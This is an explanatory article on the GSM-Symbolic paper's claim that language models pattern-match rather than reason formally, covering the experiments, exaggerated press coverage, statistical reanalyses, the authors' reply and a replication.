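# Iman Mirzadeh's public claims that language models pattern-match rather than formally reason

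## What was said in October 2024, and by whom

Iman Mirzadeh is a machine-learning researcher at Apple. Outside the field, Mirzadeh is known mostly for the claim that large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, match patterns from their training and do not formally reason. The claim goes back to *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper about grade-school arithmetic. In it, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in problems that many LLMs usually get right, made some problems longer, and added irrelevant remarks to others. Scores fell, in some cases steeply. Mirzadeh is the first of the paper's six authors. In March 2025, Mirzadeh discussed its argument without the co-authors, along with wider criticisms of AI research, in *GSMSymbolic paper*, an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk.

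Mehrdad Farajtabar, the paper's last-named author, wrote the most famous wording of the claim, "We found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models", in a 13-post thread on X that lists Mirzadeh as a collaborator. The team submitted the paper on 7 October 2024. Farajtabar posted the thread on 10 October, according to the date on the posts embedded under his name in BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason*. The quoted sentence does not appear in the paper as it stood that month.

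Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It* made the opposite mistake, calling Farajtabar the "lead study author". The paper lists six people, Mirzadeh first and Farajtabar last. In machine learning, the first-named author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last-named is usually the senior member who supervised it. Farajtabar's thread summarizes the group's paper using "we".

### What the argument is about

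Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. An LLM that does this well enough can answer questions, because a good prediction of what follows a question is an answer to it. The training method does not settle whether the LLM reasons to reach that answer.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The benchmark here is GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing, all solvable with only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. Sophie buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls were in the tube? The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

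Testers normally use chain-of-thought prompting for such questions, meaning they ask the model to write out its steps before answering. Mirzadeh and colleagues used the common "8-shot" form, in which eight solved problems come first and the new problem follows with the words "Let's think step by step."

A high score can mislead if test questions have leaked into the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers scrape training text from the internet, and GSM8K has been online since 2021. Because of this concern, Zhang, Da and colleagues, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a new replica of GSM8K, called GSM1k, to compare scores on the two.

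In this dispute, formal reasoning means reaching an answer by rules that depend only on the structure of the problem. Someone who solves the Sophie problem formally subtracts the sum of the other three numbers from the total. The same rule works if Sophie becomes Ahmed or the 31 becomes 57, and a remark about the colour of the blocks doesn't affect it. The Apple team prefers to explain models' answers as pattern matching, in which a model trained on many toy-counting problems copies the steps of those that resemble the new one.

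This account is more generous to LLMs than it may sound. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the process "goes beyond naive memorization of words" and that models can match fairly abstract reasoning steps. On an ordinary question, a good pattern matcher and a formal reasoner will both write sensible steps and get 14. They can be told apart only when the question changes in a way that keeps its structure or makes it look like a familiar problem of a different kind, which is why the Apple team altered questions.

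In the best-known altered question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The paper shows answers from two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, which both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and got 185. The authors suspect that the training data included similar-looking problems in which such a remark did call for subtraction.

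Mirzadeh and colleagues never define formal reasoning in the paper. They come closest when they write that the models' reasoning is "not formal in the common sense term". Their tests imply the definition above, but many readers took "formal reasoning" to mean just "reasoning" or even "thinking".

### The thread and the paper

Farajtabar opened the thread by asking whether models had become better at reasoning or the GSM8K test had leaked. OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 35 percent on it about three years earlier, and by October 2024 the best models scored around 95 percent. Farajtabar answered with five numbered results in the rest of the thread.

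Four of these report measurements. A model's score varied considerably between versions of the same questions. The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities* gives a range of 70 to 80 percent for one Llama model and 75 to 90 percent for one called Phi-3. Scores also moved when the team changed only the names in the questions, and moved more when they changed the numbers. Scores dropped and became more erratic as the questions grew longer. They fell furthest, by up to 65 percent, when the team added a single irrelevant clause like the one about small kiwis. Others can rerun the tests to check these findings, and can also dispute what they mean.

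The fifth statement, unlike the others, is a prediction. Farajtabar asked, "Can scaling data, models, or compute fundamentally solve this?" and answered, "We don't think so!" Scaling means training bigger models on more text with more computing power, which was how LLMs had improved up to then. At the end of the thread, Farajtabar wrote that he believed scaling would yield "better pattern-matchers" and "not necessarily better reasoners". He also thought that coping with harder variations would probably take "exponentially more data".

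The team had very little evidence for this. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues describe giving one small model, Phi-3.5, extra training on 10,000 problems with one added clause. It became slightly better at problems of that length and worse at problems with two added clauses. They conclude that more training data will probably not improve reasoning, though they note that the matter "warrants further research". That may be true, but one round of extra training on one small model is weak support even for that conclusion, and the experiment did not vary the size of the model at all. Farajtabar's phrases "we don't think so" and "not necessarily" express an opinion, but the label "result" makes it look like a finding.

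The paper's nearest equivalents to "no evidence of formal reasoning" are more tentative. In the abstract, the authors "hypothesize" that scores decline because current LLMs "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". In the conclusion, they write that the models' reasoning "may resemble sophisticated pattern matching more than true logical reasoning". The thread omits the "may" and presents pattern matching as the better explanation of the models' behaviour.

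The paper is not always more careful than the thread, however. Its introduction states, citing earlier work by other researchers, that LLMs "fall short of true logical reasoning". Its hypothesis is also bolder in content than Farajtabar's sentence, because "not capable" is a claim about what the models could ever do as they stand, whereas "we found no evidence", read literally, only reports the result of a search.

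Hardly anyone read it literally. Failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist only to the extent that the search would have found it if it did. If I look around my kitchen and see no elephant, I can conclude there isn't one, but failing to see a particular ant tells me very little about whether it's there.

The drops in score on the Apple tests show that these models were not flawless formal reasoners, since a flawless one would have scored the same on every version of a question. But a model that followed the structure of most problems and still slipped on some, or wrongly took the remark about small kiwis as an instruction, would also have lost points. The tests score final answers, so they cannot show how a model reached them, and a wrong answer to one question is weak evidence about how the model got the next one right.

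The results in GSM-Symbolic also complicate the claim of "no evidence". The paper describes o1-preview, the strongest model tested, as robust "across all levels of difficulty". Its scores hardly moved as questions grew longer, though it did stumble on irrelevant clauses. Steady scores on longer problems are what one would expect from a model that reasoned formally. They don't prove that it did, since a very good pattern matcher might manage the same, but they are some evidence, which the claim about "language models" in general overlooks.

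Farajtabar compared the models with children, asking whether a schoolchild's arithmetic marks would shift by about 10 percent just because the names in the questions changed. Most readers will feel that the answer is no, but the team did not test any students, so the human side of the comparison is an assumption.

### How the press hardened the claim

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, was an early and influential supporter. In his post *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, he called the paper "superb", recommended a "terrific X thread by senior author, Mehrdad Farajtabar", and quoted its "no evidence" line. In the post's title, he turned that line into a flat denial that LLMs reason formally.

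Besides the Apple results, Marcus's post cites a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which distracting material also threw language systems off. Marcus notes that LLMs break the rules of chess and that they multiply small numbers correctly but fail on large ones, where a calculator would be right every time. He argues that these failures are too broad and systematic to dismiss one by one. That is a fair point, and a stronger case than the Apple paper makes by itself. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with machinery that handles variables explicitly, as algebra does. He had been arguing for symbol manipulation since 2001. The Apple researchers call only for further research into models that can reason formally.

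AppleInsider's *Apple's study proves that LLM-based AI models are flawed* attributed one of Marcus's sentences to the study. Marcus had written, "There is just no way can you build reliable agents on this foundation", where an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. AppleInsider corrected the grammar of those words and added "the study concluded", but the study does not reach that conclusion or discuss agents. The article kept Marcus's slip "a few bit of irrelevant info" from later in the same sentence, which makes the source fairly clear. It also attributed Farajtabar's "no evidence" line to the study. A reader of the article would therefore have mistaken a critic's verdict and a social-media summary for the paper's formal conclusions.

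Slashdot's story, headlined "Study Done By Apple AI Scientists Proves LLMs Have No Ability to Reason", repeated both misattributions word for word. The headline presented the hypothesis as proven and left out the word "formal". Some readers were more careful, including one who objected that the researchers had no human controls and that distracting statements make people err more often too.

People in the industry also used the word "proven". In *AI's mathematical mirage*, an article for IBM, Brodsky quotes Ash Minhas, a technical content manager there, as saying, "This paper has fundamentally proven that LLMs can't reason". Minhas then speculated that GPT-4 had done better than other models because its developers had trained it on similar material, in which case it might still be "just doing pattern matching". That is possible, but if a low score shows pattern matching and a high score shows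 pattern matching with better preparation, no score could count against the view.

A Los Angeles Times column had the most sweeping headline, *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think, and possibly never will*. The "never" seems to rest on Farajtabar's answer about scaling, the least supported part of his thread. The column also says that more than 20 models "consistently" got the kiwi problem wrong, which the paper does not report. The paper prints two wrong answers to that problem, and o1-preview was right on about 77 percent of the full set of questions with irrelevant clauses. In a comment under AppleInsider's article, a reader reported that GPT-4o answered 190 to a lightly reworded version of the problem and noted that the size of the kiwis did not affect the total.

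Yet the same column quotes Farajtabar's mildest statement. Farajtabar explained on X that the models have memorized what is on the web and answer according to examples they have seen, but said "It's still a [weak] type of reasoning" (brackets in the original). By other definitions, Farajtabar added, it is not a genuine reasoning capability. This is hard to reconcile with a headline about bots that can't think. It also means that part of the dispute is about definitions. If copying and adapting solution steps counts as weak reasoning, then "LLMs can't reason" is false by one of the senior author's own definitions, even if everything in the paper is right.

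Some of the coverage was more tentative. BGR used "suggests" in its headline. Laptop Mag's *Apple agrees with Sam Altman* quoted the paper's "may resemble", although the rest of its headline was "AI is incredibly dumb". The Decoder observed that terms such as reasoning and logic are vague and come in degrees, and cited other work suggesting that LLMs do at least some probabilistic reasoning. It also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who called the study "one more piece of evidence to add to the pile". Chollet thought the existing evidence already made the conclusion "self-evident", but his phrase is about right as a description of what a single paper can contribute.

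The stronger versions of the claim still spread widely. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique of the paper, says the paper drew millions of views across social media and the web. In 2026 *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expressed annoyance that people were still sharing the results "triumphantly", as though they described that year's models.

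## The experiments behind the claim

To test whether models follow a problem's structure, Mirzadeh and colleagues needed many questions with the same structure but different details. They picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template, a question with blanks and rules for filling them.

### Building the questions

In the template for the Sophie problem, "Sophie" becomes a blank for any common first name, and "nephew" can become "cousin" or "brother". The numbers of blocks, stuffed animals and rings can each range from 5 to 100, but those three counts plus the number of bouncy balls must equal the total. Other templates require that one number divide evenly by another, because a grade-school answer should be a whole number. The team generated 50 versions of each of the 100 templates and treated the resulting 5,000 questions as 50 exams, each containing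 one version of every original question.

Software checked that no original value remained in a template and that putting the original values back gave the original answer. The researchers also read ten versions of each question. After testing the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks should catch broken questions, but a question can pass them all and still be harder than its original.

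In the original Sophie problem, for example, the total is 62 and the answer is 14. The template allows only totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so every new version has a larger answer than the original. The authors explain that they had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough valid combinations, and argue that models still calculate reliably with such numbers. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the numbers in the new questions tend to be larger than in the originals across the whole dataset.

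The team tested 25 models that were available in 2024, all far behind the frontier in late 2026. Four came from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. The other 21 were open models, which anyone can download, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Every model got the 8-shot chain-of-thought prompt. The team could not control the settings of the two o1 models, but the other 23 always chose the most likely next word fragment. Those 23 would therefore answer the same question the same way every time, so any difference in a model's results between two exams comes from the changes to the questions.

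The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Mirzadeh and colleagues report for six of the models. Every column after the first is an average over 50 exams.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
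| Gemma2-9b (tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's full table lists several models twice, once as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and once after further training to follow instructions ("tuned"). Some of these pairs have suspiciously identical entries. For example, the table shows the base version of Llama3-8b rising from 61.0 percent on the originals to 74.6 on the new versions, which is exactly the tuned version's score. This looks like a copying error, and it is still in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. The paper's charts match the table's main scores for the tuned versions of Gemma2-9b and Llama3-8b, so those scores are safer to use.

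### New names and numbers

With new names and numbers, the tuned Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0 to 79.1 percent. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and the tuned Llama3-8b rose slightly, from 74.0 to 74.6. The authors write that all models did worse on the new questions, and their chart shows a drop for each model it includes, but it measures that drop from the full GSM8K test set. Both Llama3-8b and o1-mini did better on the new questions than on the 100 questions that the templates came from.

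If models match patterns, they should do best on questions close to those they trained on and become less reliable as the details differ more. Gemma2-9b's drop fits that, and so does the spread between exams. The gap between the worst and best exams was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, though critics dispute how much of this is more than chance.

Contamination would also explain the drops, as the authors suggest. By their count, 21 of the 25 models did unusually well on the original questions.

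The team then changed names and numbers separately and charted the results for six models. New names barely affected the averages, and five of the six models scored slightly higher than on the originals, including Gemma2-9b at 88.6. But the team found the variation from one exam to another "striking and concerning" even with only the names changed, with a standard deviation of about two points. New numbers lowered scores more, bringing Gemma2-9b down to 83.1.

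Contamination predicts this result. A model that had memorized the answer to the Sophie problem would still be right if Sophie became Ahmed, because the answer would still be 14. It would go wrong only when the numbers changed. Arithmetic errors would produce the same result, since new names don't change the calculations. It is less clear what the pattern-matching account predicts, because a model that copies abstract solution steps would use the same steps whatever the numbers are.

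Phi-3-medium fits less well. It scored 89.0 on the originals, 91.8 with new names and 89.0 with new numbers, but only 82.5 with both. If remembered answers or bad arithmetic were the whole problem, new numbers alone should have lowered its score. A model that relies on a question's resemblance to familiar text might well cope with one kind of change but fail with both, so this result somewhat favours the authors' explanation.

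The researchers also checked the arithmetic by extracting every equation that Gemma2-9b wrote in its answers. On GSM8K, 98.9 percent of the equations were correct, against 98.3 percent on the new questions. This small difference grows when a solution takes several calculations. If a problem takes four and the errors are independent, the model would get all four right about 95.7 percent of the time on GSM8K and 93.4 percent on the new questions. On this rough estimate, arithmetic errors account for around two of the eight points that Gemma2-9b lost.

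### Longer questions

For the next test, the team added clauses that do change the answer. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the total is $6 + $25 = $31. The first added clause lowers the rate again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, which makes the total $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. The second then takes 25 percent off any bill over $10, which brings the total to $18.

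Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1 percent to 64.8 percent with one more clause and to 44.8 percent with two. With two more clauses, GPT-4o lost about seven points, while o1-preview rose from 92.7 percent to 94.0 percent.

The authors argue that the number of steps grows steadily as they add clauses, but the scores fall faster and faster. They take this to fit pattern matching, because a close match in the training data should be harder to find for a more complicated question. But they note that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step. In the phone problem, the first added clause gives another price per minute. The second requires comparing the bill with a threshold and taking off a percentage. If the second clause tends to be harder, that alone would make scores fall faster.

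Longer problems also give any solver more chances to go wrong. *Word problems*, a review of research on what makes such problems difficult, reports that pupils make far more errors on two-step problems than on one-step problems. This doesn't show that the pupils are matching patterns. A formal reasoner could also find longer problems harder, so this test deserves the least weight.

Arithmetic errors are not the main cause. On the longest questions, 97.1 percent of Gemma2-9b's equations were correct. Even if each problem took six calculations, about 84 percent of its solutions should have had no arithmetic errors, but it scored only 41.8 percent. In most of its wrong answers, it must have chosen the wrong calculations or left some out.

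### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in accuracy came from GSM-NoOp, the set of questions with irrelevant clauses. The name refers to a "no-op", a programming instruction that does nothing.

The correct total in the kiwi problem is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b correctly worked out that Sunday's count was 88, but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis to get 83 and gave a total of 44 + 58 + 83 = 185. Their only mistake was this subtraction, which they calculated correctly but the problem didn't call for.

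Phi-3-mini answered 80.7 percent of questions correctly when they had new names and numbers, but only 18.0 percent when they also included an irrelevant detail. GPT-4o fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent, and o1-preview from 92.7 to 77.4. Training-data contamination can't explain much of these drops, because the names and numbers were new in both cases.

The well-known figure of 65 percent is a drop in percentage points, from Phi-3-mini's 83.7 percent on the full GSM8K test. The model lost nearly four fifths of its correct answers. The difference between percentage points and share of correct answers also matters for the paper's observation that newer models declined more than older ones. The older Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 lost 29.6 points and GPT-4o lost 32. But the Mistral model started at only 39.7 percent, so it lost three quarters of its correct answers, while GPT-4o lost a third.

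Pattern matching predicts this kind of failure well if similar remarks in the training data usually called for subtraction. Mirzadeh and his coauthors report that models also tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a "discount", whatever the context.

The main rival explanation is that the models read the extra clause as a hint. People who set problems don't usually mention small kiwis for no reason, so a solver might suppose that the small ones don't count. Children seem to make a similar assumption at least sometimes. According to *Word problems*, irrelevant information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. But *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, a study of pupils in grades 3 to 6, found that problems with irrelevant numbers were no harder than standard ones.

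Leaving out some small kiwis is much easier to defend as a sensible reading than the mistake o1-preview made on another problem. In that problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The question asks what Liam should pay now, which is $291, but o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered $261.90.

Freda Shi and colleagues had already tested language models with distractors in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They added sentences about details such as a character's shoe size. When an added sentence was closer to the topic, they took care that it could not change the answer, as it might if family members were sharing money. The Apple team describes no comparable precaution for GSM-NoOp and never released the questions, so outsiders can't check whether all of its distractors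 were irrelevant.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) wrote their own version of GSM-NoOp and looked at what happens inside a model when it fails. They used Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than any open model in the Apple study. It processes text in 80 successive layers, and they trained simple detectors to read information from each layer just before the answer.

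By layer 22, the detectors could no longer pick up the names and objects in the story. The numbers from the question appeared at layer 40, and the answer became readable between that layer and the last. To find where the model selects the operations to perform, Qu and Gomes took pairs of problems that differed by one operation and copied internal activity from one to the other. This placed the planning step at around layer 36, which was also where distractors interfered. When the researchers strengthened the influence of a small group of the model's components, the model correctly answered about half of the problems that distractors had caused it to get wrong.

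This model drops the names, chooses the operations and then fills in the numbers, much as the Apple team's templates separate a problem's structure from its details. That counts against the crude version of pattern matching, in which the model responds to surface wording. It is compatible with the version Mirzadeh and colleagues defend, in which models match abstract steps, because a model that copied a familiar but wrong step would also go wrong while choosing operations.

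### Showing the models what to ignore

If unclear wording were the problem, good examples should help. To test this, Mirzadeh and his co-authors changed the eight solved examples that come before each GSM-NoOp question in two ways.

In one test, all eight solved examples in the prompt were versions of the same question with different numbers and no distractor. The model could see the right steps eight times and only had to repeat them. Phi-3-medium and the tuned Llama3-8b hardly improved, going from 29.4 to 30.2 percent and from 18.6 to 19.6 percent. Two weaker models improved much more. Mistral-7b-v0.1 rose from 16.2 to 62.5 percent, and Gemma2b, which could solve only about 12 percent of ordinary GSM8K questions, rose from 4.7 to 48.3 percent.

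The authors call this "a very notable observation" but don't explain it. A likely explanation is that the weaker models copied the steps in the examples, which gives the right answer in this test. If so, Phi-3-medium and Llama3-8b failed because they took account of the new clause and handled it badly, instead of simply copying the nearest example. One could reply that they were following a stronger pattern from training, but then "pattern matching" covers both copying the examples and departing from them, and it's hard to say what result would have counted against the claim.

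This test also does little to rule out the possibility that models are interpreting the clause reasonably. After eight versions of a question with no remark about size, a remark about size in the ninth might seem even more significant.

The other test is better in this respect. Its eight examples were different GSM-NoOp questions, each with its own distractor and a solution that ignored it. A person would probably catch on after two or three. Llama3-8b's score barely changed, at 19.2 percent, and Phi-3-medium's fell to 22.6. The authors conclude that the failures come from "deeper issues in their reasoning processes" that examples cannot fix. That is a fair inference for these two models, or at least unclear wording is no longer enough to explain their failures. But the paper gives results in these tests for only four open models, and not for GPT-4o or o1-preview, which might have learned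 more from the examples.

### The experiment that bears on scaling

The team bases its case against scaling on an experiment in which it fine-tuned, or further trained, Phi-3.5-mini. The 10,000 training questions came from only 50 templates, separate from those in the test, so the model saw about 200 versions of each problem. Over five rounds of training, it improved slightly on questions with one added clause, like those it had trained on, but got worse on questions with two. In a related test, the team included questions with one added clause among the solved examples it gave five models, and this didn't help them on questions with two added clauses either.

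The model improved mainly on questions like the ones it had just studied, as a pattern matcher should. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model worse at other things however it solves problems, and this set was only 50 problems repeated with different numbers. Training on several lengths at once, or on many more templates, would have been a fairer test of whether the model could learn to handle longer questions.

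The result is even weaker evidence about scaling. An experiment on one small model can show that a particular kind of extra data failed to help that model. To draw conclusions about scaling in general, the team would have needed to train models of several sizes from the start on increasing amounts of varied text.

Mirzadeh's team tested tuned Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On questions with two added clauses, the models scored 4.5, 41.8 and 63.4 percent, respectively. The larger models also scored higher on the ordinary GSM-Symbolic questions, but they kept more of that accuracy as the questions grew longer. The scores with two added clauses were 11, 53 and 72 percent of the ordinary scores. The models may differ in more than size, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it is some evidence against the paper's conclusion.

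The larger models were better at arithmetic problems but not clearly better at ignoring distractors. On GSM-NoOp, the same three models scored 15.7, 22.3 and 30.0 percent, which is 39, 28 and 34 percent of their scores without a distractor. o1-preview kept 83 percent of its score. Mirzadeh and his co-authors suggest that the o1 models' advantage may come from better training data and from further training after the initial stage.

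## Reanalyses, a replication and the authors' reply

Each score in the Apple paper comes from an exam of 100 questions, so some variation between scores is due to chance. A month after the paper came out, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) asked how much of the reported variation went beyond chance. ICLR Blogposts later published their statistical critique.

### How much scores move by chance

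They start from a deliberately simple model, in which an LLM has the same chance p of answering any question correctly. The number of correct answers on an exam of N questions then has a standard deviation of √(N × p × (1 − p)). For Gemma2-9b, which averaged 79.1 percent, this is √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 4.1 points. The paper reports a standard deviation of 2.99, so Gemma2-9b's scores varied less than the simple model predicts.

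The gap between the best and worst exams adds nothing new, although it sounds more alarming. Among 50 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 2.99, that is about 13 points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found a gap of just over 12. They thought it "interesting that this variation even exists", but some variation is to be expected from a solver that makes occasional mistakes.

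The simple model overstates the spread because some questions are easier than others. Ivanova and colleagues would have preferred to give each template its own probability, but the Apple team had not published results for individual questions. Suppose, for example, that Gemma2-9b always solved 61 of the templates, never solved three, and had an even chance on the other 36. It would average 79 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, almost exactly what the paper reports. Many other mixtures would fit too, but all of them include templates that the model solves in some versions and not in others. So Gemma2-9b was inconsistent, even though its scores varied no more than expected by chance. We can't tell from the spread alone whether bad reasoning or bad arithmetic was the cause.

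Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores varied more as questions grew longer, and took this as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder. Ivanova and colleagues call it "a trivial consequence" of the lower scores, because variance depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer, and this is largest when p is one half. A model that falls from 80 percent towards 50 should vary more, whatever the reason for the fall. The formula correctly predicts an increase, but not quite its size. With two added clauses, Gemma2-9b's standard deviation doubled from 2.99 to 6.00, whereas the formula predicts a rise from 4.1 to 4.9. Either something else affected the variation or the hardest exams had fewer than 100 questions.

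### Did the scores really fall?

The Apple team's case for a general decline rests largely on its report that, for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was more than one standard deviation above the average on the new ones. Ivanova and colleagues call this criterion "hand-wavy". One problem is that it treats the original score as a fixed number, although that score is a single result on 100 questions.

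The choice of test matters for Gemma2-9b, which got 87 of the 100 original questions right. A one-sample test would treat that 87 as exact and compare it with an average over 50 exams whose standard error is only about 0.4 points. The drop of eight points would then look almost certain to be real. But 87 out of 100 is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent, which barely includes the 79.1 percent on the new questions. Even that range may be too narrow, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that standard methods give error bars that are too small on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

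Ivanova and colleagues therefore used Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both scores. Only three models did significantly worse on the new questions: Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model. One, the base version of Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results are probably not real. The Llama3-8b score is one of the suspicious duplicates in the paper's table. Gemma-7b's score, which appears to fall from 50.0 to 25.6 percent, is another, since the table also lists 25.6 for the model's tuned version.

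The other 21 models may also have declined. With a single set of 100 originals, a model scoring around 80 percent has to drop by about eight points before the result counts as significant, so a real drop of five points would usually go undetected. The test also doesn't use the pairing between each new question and its original. Comparing matched questions would have detected smaller changes, but Ivanova and colleagues needed the unpublished results to do that.

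If the original questions were just another exam of the same kind, about one model in six, or roughly four of the 25, should have scored more than a standard deviation above its average on them. Twenty-one did, which would be overwhelming evidence if the models were independent. But many are different sizes or versions of the same model, and three pairs have identical scores on both the original and the new questions, so the total counts each of those results twice.

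Besides, all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions. If they all did well, the most likely reason is that the questions were easy, and testing more models wouldn't change that. For instance, if the originals had smaller numbers, nearly every model would score higher on them, whether or not it had seen them in training.

To deal with the overlap between models, Ivanova and colleagues picked one from each of seven groups and tested whether the seven tended to decline together. Using the largest model in each group, they got a p-value of 0.047, meaning a pattern at least this strong would turn up 4.7 percent of the time if nothing had really changed. Using the smallest, they got 0.078, so the two results fall just on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. They fairly describe this as some evidence of a decline, "albeit weak". Because all seven models were tested on the same original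 questions, the evidence also shows only that the new questions were harder for them, not why.

Ivanova and colleagues suspected that the choice of numbers contributed to the drop in accuracy. They gave two of the models plain addition problems and used the results to estimate how often each would get all the arithmetic right in the Sophie problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1 percent with the Apple team's number ranges and 86.6 percent with smaller numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model actually lost across all the questions. For Llama3-8b, the gap was only 0.8 points.

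The Phi-3.5-mini estimate is probably too pessimistic. The model scored 82.1 percent overall, so if arithmetic errors alone made it miss 18 percent of typical questions, they would account for all its wrong answers. The estimate also concerns only one template. The Apple team reports nearly perfect addition and subtraction with answers of up to four digits, based on at least 1,000 problems of each type and length. But it gives those results for Gemma2-9b and Phi-3-medium, not Phi-3.5-mini, so both sides may be right about the models they tested.

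None of this applies to the questions with irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on those questions, and that all seven models in each of their groups declined. They considered this the most interesting result in the paper and suggested trying a prompt that warns the model that some information may not matter.

### The authors' reply

On 27 August 2025, the Apple team revised the paper and added an appendix replying to Ivanova and colleagues. All six authors signed it, and it is the claim's fullest written clarification under Mirzadeh's name. They thank their critics and don't contest the calculations, but they object to the assumptions and attribute the disagreement to a "fundamentally different philosophical view" of reasoning.

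The authors think chance is the wrong baseline. A student who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones will score 50 percent on an exam with ten of each, and will get the same ten questions right every time. Modeling the exam as 20 coin flips gives the same expected score of 10, but with a variance of 5. The authors expect a "true reasoner" to be as consistent as the student when only the names in a problem change. It should solve the renamed version of any problem it solved before, with probability 1, and fail the renamed version of any it failed, so the standard deviation of its total score would be 0. They then show that Gemma2-9b does not behave like this.

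This is a reasonable account of what formal reasoning would look like, and it is clearer than anything in the first version of the paper. It also rightly focuses on evidence from individual questions instead of total scores. The two sides are closer here than the word "philosophical" suggests. Ivanova and colleagues would have preferred a model in which each template has its own probability of success, and the Apple team's ideal reasoner is the case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

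No real solver meets this standard. In a footnote, the authors grant that people also vary, but write that they "believe this variance is extremely small" on such simple problems, especially when people can write down their working. They cite no measurements. By the same binomial formula, a pupil who understands every problem but makes a careless mistake on one in 20 would have scores on 100-question exams with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. GPT-4o averaged 94.9 percent on the new questions with a standard deviation of 1.87 points, so on these figures it is no less consistent than that pupil.

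The argument works better against weaker models. Gemma2-9b averaged 88.6 percent with only the names changed, and a pupil would have to be very careless to fail one problem in nine through carelessness alone. But the authors go too far when they say that changing only the names removes the influence of arithmetic mistakes. The calculations stay equally hard, but a solver can still get the same calculation right one time and wrong the next.

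A person's slips are more or less random. Most of the models in the study always give the same answer to the same question, so a slip can appear or disappear only when the wording changes. An error that would look like carelessness in a pupil will therefore look like sensitivity to names in a model. Their rule for failed questions has a similar problem. It suits a pupil who doesn't know the method, but a pupil who knew the method and miscopied a number should usually get the renamed version right.

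The authors leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions and acknowledge that they "should have articulated our assumptions more clearly" from the start, but they did not soften the abstract. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current LLMs "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and replicate steps from their training data. The revision changed the wording to "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and "attempt to replicate" those steps. In both abstracts, they also write that every model declines when only the numbers change, although Phi-3-medium's score did not fall in that test.

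### Twenty models, run again

Without the question-level results, anyone comparing matched questions had to run the models again. The three researchers who showed in 2026 that the new questions contain larger numbers reran 20 of the 21 open models. They used a mixed model, a statistical method that here accounts for differences in difficulty among the 100 templates, to test whether a language model did worse on the new versions than on the originals of the same problems.

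Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions, but the drop was statistically significant for only eight. Running 20 tests should produce about one false positive by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

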